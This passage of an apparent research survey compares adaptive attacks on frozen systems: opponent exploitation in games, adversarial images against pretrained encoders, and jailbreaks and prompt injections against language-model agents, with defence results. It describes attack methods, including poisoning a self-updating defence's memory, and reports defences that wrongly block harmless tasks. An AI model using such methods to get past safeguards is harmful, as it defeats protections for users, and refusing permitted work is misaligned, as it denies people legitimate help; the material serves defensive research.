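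The experiments stopped at level 2, so no opponent modelled a level-2 agent. In the box game, an adversary that could simulate a level-2 agent would know which box the agent was about to choose. Agents at higher levels have the same weakness against an adversary one level above them, and only randomness removes it.

### Networks that summarise their opponent during play

A frozen network can adapt if its summary of the situation includes evidence about the opponent. In *Representational Geometry of Social Inference and Generalization in a Competitive Game*, Ostrow, Yang and Seo trained a recurrent network to play matching pennies. The network carried an internal state from one round to the next, and its only inputs were its own previous choice and reward. It trained against 310 opponents, switching to a new one every 150 rounds without warning. Some opponents repeated a pattern, some based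 their choices on recent moves, and some looked for biases in the network's play.

The network then faced 193 opponents from five other classes, including two kinds of Q-learner. It did about as well against each class as a network trained on that class alone. Where Ostrow and colleagues could measure its adaptation clearly, it adjusted within about 20 rounds.

The network's internal state held a usable description of the opponent. For the training opponents, a simple classifier could identify the opponent from the state with 95% accuracy after 20 rounds and 100% after 50. When Ostrow and colleagues shifted the state towards that of a different opponent, the network's reward fell to chance level. The map from history to internal state was fixed in these tests, but the state kept changing.

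However, many of the unseen opponents were not very new to the network. For 129 of the 193, its internal state was close to one that a training opponent had produced, and for only 42 was it far from any such state. The Q-learners adapted to the network's play, but Ostrow and colleagues trained no opponent to beat it. The results show that the network can generalise to new opponents, but not that it can resist one that learns how it adapts.

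Other methods try to widen the range of training opponents or predict what an opponent will do next. According to the overview in *SOM*, OEOM keeps generating new opponents with population-based training, and MBOM simulates several levels of reasoning and mixes the predictions. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) has a language model imitate an opponent in repeated negotiations, based on the opponent's average behaviour so far. The paper proves that averaging does not stop the underlying learning method from adapting to an opponent that changes. But an opponent that starts generous and then turns tough could still benefit from its earlier record for a while, much like the opponent that switched from up to down.

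### Learning to adapt in a few steps

A recurrent network changes only its internal state during play. L2E, which Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) introduced in *L2E*, updates the network's weights, so it can change the representation too. Ordinary retraining takes too many games for this, so L2E looks for starting weights θ that become good after very few updates. Against opponent O, one update is

θ_O = θ − α · ∇L_O(θ)

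where L_O is the agent's loss against O and α is the step size. Training does not minimise the loss at θ. It minimises the total loss at the updated weights θ_O, over many opponents.

L2E generates these opponents itself. It trains some to do as well as possible against the agent after the agent has adapted to them, and others to behave differently from all those it already has. Wu and colleagues then let the agent make three updates against each of five test opponents in Leduc poker. They compared it with MAML, an earlier method of the same kind that they trained on random or hand-written opponents, and with an agent that builds an explicit model of its opponent. The figures are average returns:

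| Test opponent | L2E | MAML | Explicit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always calls | 1.34 | −0.23 | −0.01 |
| Plays at random | 0.42 | 1.27 | 0.30 |
| Bets according to its hand | 0.38 | −1.42 | −0.13 |
| Plays close to equilibrium | −0.03 | −0.77 | −0.36 |
| Sees the agent's cards | −1.15 | −2.93 | −1.82 |

L2E did best against every opponent except the random one, where MAML may have had an advantage because its training included random opponents. L2E roughly broke even against equilibrium play, which is reassuring because no player can expect to profit from such an opponent.

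All five test opponents were fixed, though. The opponents that L2E trained to resist adaptation come closer to a real adversary, but each follows the same policy before and after the agent's update. None learned to behave one way while the agent was adapting and another way afterwards. Wu and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors test suggests how an opponent that did so could win. After three updates against an opponent that always played rock, the agent played paper almost exclusively. If the opponent had then switched to scissors, it would have won nearly every round until the agent adapted again.

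That test also showed a tradeoff between adapting quickly and being hard to exploit. L2E's starting policy was close to the uniform mix but not equal to it, so it was slightly exploitable even before the first update. An agent that started from the exact uniform mix adapted more slowly.

### When adapting is itself the weakness

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, tested whether an adversary can exploit an agent's ability to adapt. They trained an agent to play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against randomly generated opponents, and it learned to identify its opponent and move to a best response within a single match. They then froze its weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the first, pushing it to cooperate on terms that gave the new agent the larger share of the reward.

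A simple version of extortion works with the payoffs given earlier. Suppose the opponent cooperates 60% of the time after the agent has cooperated, and never after it has defected. An agent that always cooperates then averages 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (−3) = −1.8 a round, and one that always defects averages −2, so an agent that learns well will cooperate. The opponent then averages −0.6 a round, which is better than the −1 each player would get from mutual cooperation.

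The adapting agent earns −1.8, the most it can against this opponent. But a frozen agent that played tit-for-tat would do better if the opponent learned. Defecting against tit-for-tat gains one point now and loses two in the next round, so the opponent's best response is to cooperate, and both players then earn −1.

When Weis and colleagues trained two extorting agents against each other, both became more cooperative. Agents also learned to cooperate when half their training matches were against other learners and half against randomly generated opponents. If they trained only against another learner, or if the experimenters told them whom they were facing, they ended up defecting. Cooperation can't solve the problem in a zero-sum game, because the players can't both gain from it.

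*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) treats the decision to keep learning as part of an agent's strategy. It pairs each pretrained policy with an update rule and compares the combinations. In simulated markets, two pricing policies that had trained separately could earn less than under ordinary competition if neither adapted to the other. Policies trained with UCB, a standard method for balancing exploration and reward, kept prices high with their training partners, but opponents that played a best response could often exploit them. A small example based on the prisoner's dilemma paired tit-for-tat with win-stay, lose-shift, an easily exploited policy, and let each player choose whether to keep learning. At equilibrium, the exploitable policy kept learning and tit-for-tat stayed fixed.

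## Do pretrained encoders and language-model agents fail in the same way?

Many developers download a pretrained encoder, a network that has already learned to turn any image into a list of numbers (its features), and train only a small classifier to interpret them. The encoder is the representation and the classifier is the policy. Developers of language-model agents often keep the model's weights fixed too, and protect the agent with instructions and filters. In both cases, an opponent can study the fixed encoder or language model.

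### Attacks on a shared encoder

Anyone who downloads a published encoder has a copy of part of every application that uses it. An attacker can therefore prepare images that mislead the encoder without knowing what any application does with the features. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that aims to change each image in a way that is hard to notice, so that the application puts it in the same class as one particular image the attacker has picked. The attack tries to do this by giving both images nearly the same features.

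Lei and colleagues attacked ten encoders trained by different methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The applications classified images from CIFAR-10, STL10 or ANIMALS10, each of which has ten classes, and the attacker prepared the attack with one of the same three collections. Averaged over the encoders, the attack succeeded on more than 93% of images in seven of the nine combinations of attacker's and application's collections. Success rates ranged from 61%, when the attacker used CIFAR-10 and the application classified ANIMALS10, to 100%.

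The attack still worked after users fine-tuned the encoder for their own task. Average success rates for the six encoders tested ranged from 84% to 100%, probably because fine-tuning had changed the encoders very little. The attack also worked on CLIP, a larger encoder trained on images and text, with average success rates from 89% to nearly 100%. Attackers who had a different encoder from the application's succeeded on 56% to 81% of images on average, though results for individual pairs of encoders ranged from 4% to almost 100%. All the encoders in that test had the same architecture and training data, which probably made the attack easier to transfer.

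These results point to a failure of the representation. Suppose a classifier takes features as input, and its loss changes by at most M per unit of distance between them. If the features of two images are a distance d apart, their losses for any class can differ by at most M · d. As d shrinks, only an extremely sensitive classifier can treat the images differently, and that sensitivity would itself be a weakness. But Lei and colleagues trained their classifiers only on unaltered images, so the attack results alone do not show how much a better classifier could recover.

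### Retraining only the classifier

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*, provide a comparison that helps answer this. Their classifier had to tell airplanes from cars in CIFAR-10 photographs, using features from a large pretrained encoder. They trained it on ordinary images, then on attacked images, and finally trained the whole network on attacked images. The attacker had full access to the system each time. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly:

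| What learned from attacked images | Unaltered images | 20-step attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.5 | 19.1 | 2.1 |
| The classifier only | 97.3 | 65.8 | 45.3 |
| The whole network | 99.3 | 95.4 | 96.4 |

AutoAttack is a standard collection of attacks, three of which work when there are only two classes. A new classifier on the same features recovered 43 percentage points against AutoAttack, so part of the weakness was a policy failure. Letting the encoder change recovered another 51 points, which suggests a representation failure. But the classifier was a single linear layer, and a larger one might have made better use of the same features.

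### Filtering images before they reach the encoder

Adversarial training, which trains a whole network on attacked images, is slow. Liu and colleagues cite a small network that needs an hour of ordinary training but more than 20 hours of adversarial training. They therefore left the encoder unchanged and placed a trained filter, CRoPD, in front of it. The filter compresses and reconstructs each image, and it is trained to produce compressed versions that change little when someone attacks the image. Training the filter requires no access to the encoder.

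The attacker in these tests knew the defence completely and could calculate how any change to an image would affect the filter, the encoder and the classifier together. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers without the filter, then with it:

| Dataset | Unaltered images | 20-step attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.6 / 79.3 | 1.2 / 40.3 | 5.1 / 66.1 |
| ImagenetTe (10 classes of larger photographs) | 96.9 / 83.8 | 21.6 / 54.8 | 1.7 / 60.7 |
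| CIFAR-100 | 81.1 / 80.1 | 4.4 / 56.6 | 9.8 / 18.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 67.2 / 65.8 | 7.1 / 18.7 | – |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.9 / 99.8 | 30.3 / 95.2 | – |

An attacker can use whichever attack works best, so the lowest accuracy is the one that matters. On CIFAR-10, that is 40.3%, down from 48.0% when the attack took only ten steps. Accuracy was higher against AutoAttack, which is meant to be the harder test. This suggests that AutoAttack did not work properly against this filter, and a better attack might push accuracy below 40.3%.

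Which filter looks best also depends on the attack. On CIFAR-100, CRoPD scored higher than ARAE, an older filter, under the 20-step attack (56.6% versus 47.9%) but lower under AutoAttack (18.3% versus 23.5%).

Liu and colleagues also prove that the loss an attack can add is limited by how far it moves the compressed image and how sensitive the later stages are. This gives a reason to train the filter as they did, but the guarantee may be weak because the later stages include the original encoder, which can be very sensitive.

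### Fine-tuning the encoder

Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, change the encoder instead. Their defence, ZePAD, fine-tunes two public encoders on attacked images and adds a third encoder that the developer trains on the application's own unaltered images. Each has its own classifier, and ZePAD gives more weight to the more confident ones. If m is the probability a classifier assigns to its first choice, its weight is proportional to

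m · e^(3(m − 0.5))

A classifier that is 90% sure therefore counts about six times as much as one that is 50% sure.

Tests of ZePAD covered 11 ways of training the original encoder and six datasets. With encoders trained on CIFAR-10, average accuracy under attack rose most on SVHN, from 13.1% to 87.0%, and least on STL10, from 52.0% to 73.1%. Accuracy on unaltered SVHN images also rose, from 66.4% to 94.6%, probably in large part because of the third encoder. In a separate test on ANIMALS10, removing that encoder lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 91.7% to 84.5%, slightly below the undefended system's.

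The attacker knew much less in the tests of ZePAD than in the tests of CRoPD. In the main experiments, it targeted one of the two public encoders. In a harder test, it had access to both, and ZePAD still classified 89.1% of attacked SVHN images correctly. But this attacker did not have the developer's own encoder and did not target the combined system.

Much of ZePAD's protection comes from encoders that the attack did not target. In the ANIMALS10 test, using three encoders without adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 35.5% to 59.4%, and the complete defence reached 74.7%. About 60% of the gain did not require adversarial training, and an attacker with a copy of the whole system might be able to undo that part. ZePAD's higher scores therefore do not show that it is a better defence than CRoPD.

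### Fixed defences for language-model agents

Language-model agents face two common kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user words a harmful request so that the model complies. In a prompt injection, an attacker gives the agent malicious instructions, often by planting them in material it reads while working for someone else. Designers tune a fixed defence to the attacks they know about, but an attacker can revise a failed attempt and try again.

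Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, measured the difference with harmful requests from a benchmark called HarmBench. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model. One test used prompts prepared in advance. In the other two, automated attackers called AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming revised their prompts after seeing the agent's responses, up to a fixed number of queries. The figures are percentages of attacks that succeeded:

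| Defence | Prepared prompts | AutoDAN-Turbo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6 | 98.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.2 | 97.9 | 39.9 |
| SafeHarbor | 9.6 | 93.4 | 35.2 |
| DRIFT | 16.6 | 79.7 | 50.7 |
| GuardAgent | 18.2 | 87.8 | 47.4 |
| SED (updates itself) | 3.1 | 17.8 | 7.8 |

Llama Guard 3 screens what users send, and SafeHarbor looks up relevant safety rules. They were the two best fixed defences against prepared prompts but the two worst against AutoDAN-Turbo. But they stayed ahead of DRIFT and GuardAgent under X-Teaming, so adaptation does not always reverse the ranking. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DRIFT, whose main purpose is to isolate injected instructions.

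Attack success also depends heavily on the underlying model. Without any defence, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 30% of the time against GLM-5.2 and 19% against Kimi K3. On Kimi K3, SED did only slightly better than SafeHarbor, with attack success rates of 10.4% and 12.2% respectively.

Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, found another reversal when they tested three hand-written defences against malicious user instructions. With fixed attacks, Shield was the best of the three defences, and 36.1% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 66.3% against an undefended agent. When the attacker revised its prompts, Shield was the worst of the three, and 42.2% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 36.1% against the undefended agent.

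The undefended agent's rate was lower in the adaptive test, so the two tests must differ in more than whether the attacker adapts, and only comparisons within each test are meaningful. The percentages are consistent with 83 test tasks, in which case Shield failed on only five more than the undefended agent. It is therefore unclear whether Shield made things worse, but its large advantage disappeared in the adaptive test.

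### Defences that update themselves

Le and colleagues designed SED to learn from failures without changing the model's weights. After each task, a separate call to the same model judges whether the agent did something harmful. If so, SED writes a rule about what to look for and how to respond, and files it in a tree with more general rules above more specific ones. Before the next task, it selects up to three relevant rules and adds them and the more general rules above them to the agent's instructions.

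AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate fell from 98% to 42% when the agent could consult a store of successful attacks. Turning those records into rules reduced it to 28%, and organising the rules into a tree reduced it to 18%. Both later steps made the stored material more general, which suggests that the agent benefits from more than recognising old attacks.

Much of the protection remained when SED stopped learning. In a test on GLM-5.2, X-Teaming succeeded 23.4% of the time without a defence, 13.4% when SED froze its rules after the first 100 harmful requests, and 9.4% when it kept updating them.

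The AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming attacks aimed to get past SED's rules, not to influence which rules it learned. An attacker who knows how SED learns might try to fill its memory with rules that block legitimate work. SED can learn some such rules even without an attacker. On one set of harmless tasks, the agent scored 66.9% without SED, 64.7% with frozen rules from earlier attacks and 63.1% when SED kept learning. The judge had misclassified some legitimate tasks as harmful, and the resulting rules blocked similar tasks.

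Ruan and colleagues' defence, HARD, also leaves the model unchanged. A language model reads records of failed runs and rewrites either the security policy that the agent reads or the rules that block its actions. HARD cut the success rate of fixed attacks by the user from 66.3% to 12.1%, or by about four fifths. Against the attacker that revised its prompts, it cut the rate from 36.1% to 26.5%, or by about a quarter. (For fixed attacks, the paper's text gives a slightly higher average of 15.4% with HARD.)

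Another attacker spread its harmful goal over a series of innocent-looking requests. It succeeded 4.8% of the time when HARD had rewritten only the policy, but 12.1% when HARD had also rewritten the blocking rules. Against fixed attacks, rewriting both had worked better than rewriting only the policy. Ruan and colleagues suggest that blocking rules catch superficial patterns, which leaves fewer failures to draw on when writing general principles into the policy. The gap between 4.8% and 12.1% is only about six tasks out of 83, but it fits the idea that narrow rules work best against familiar attacks.

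Automatic updates can also make a defence too strict. In a test with false instructions planted in the agent's memory, GPT-5.5 rewrote the defence and reduced the attack success rate from 63.9% to 20.3%. But the share of users' tasks that the agent completed under attack also fell, from 57.8% to 7.2%.

### Training the model with an attacker

Developers who can change the model's weights have another option. AdvGame, the joint training method in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, has an attacking model rewrite requests and rewards it when the defending model treats a harmful request as harmless or a harmless one as harmful. An earlier method, Self-RedTeam, uses a single model for both roles. With the model Qwen2.5-7B, the percentages of attacks that succeeded were:

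| Training | Prepared prompts | PAIR (adaptive) | TAP (adaptive) | GCG (adaptive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 45.0 | 48.8 | 61.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 23.4 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 |

AdvGame did far better than Self-RedTeam against prepared prompts and two adaptive attacks that write readable text. GCG produces unreadable text, which AdvGame's training deliberately excluded. Self-RedTeam did slightly better against GCG, although with Llama 3.1-8B AdvGame led by one point. As with the Go programs retrained on ring positions, the protection was strongest against attacks similar to those in training.

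The training was more effective when the attacker could improve. When the attacker learned only to produce requests in the right format, the success rate of another set of prepared jailbreaks rose from 8.5% to 16.6%. The safer models also refused more harmless requests. Llama's compliance fell from 98.8% to 69.9% on a test of harmless requests that look harmful.

### How far does the likeness go?

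An attacker with a copy of an encoder can finish preparing before sending anything to the application. A detector that looks for series of similar queries would then find nothing, and replacing the classifier may not help either. Attackers that learn from an agent's responses need repeated attempts, which gives a defence time to react. In one run of 100 harmful requests, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 98 against the undefended agent, typically at the third attempt. With SED it succeeded on only ten, typically after 11 or 12 attempts. Not all attacks on language models fit this contrast, since GCG requires access to the model's weights. The theorems on linear sketches do not give a query limit for either kind of system.

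The failures also seem to come from different parts of the two systems. Retraining the classifier left much of the encoder's weakness in place, whereas SED stopped most attacks on the agent just by adding text to its instructions. The frozen language model could therefore recognise most of these attacks with suitable guidance. This makes the undefended agent's failures look more like policy failures, and the fixed defences seem to have relied on rules that were too narrow.

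The added text also changes the model's internal activations, much as hiding the blocker's pose did for the simulated runner, so this comparison does not completely isolate the policy. Either cause could explain the attacks that still beat SED. AdvGame's results cannot distinguish between the two causes, because its training changes the whole model. A more direct test would be to train a classifier on the frozen model's activations, check whether it can separate the remaining attacks from harmless requests, and then let a new attacker try to defeat it.
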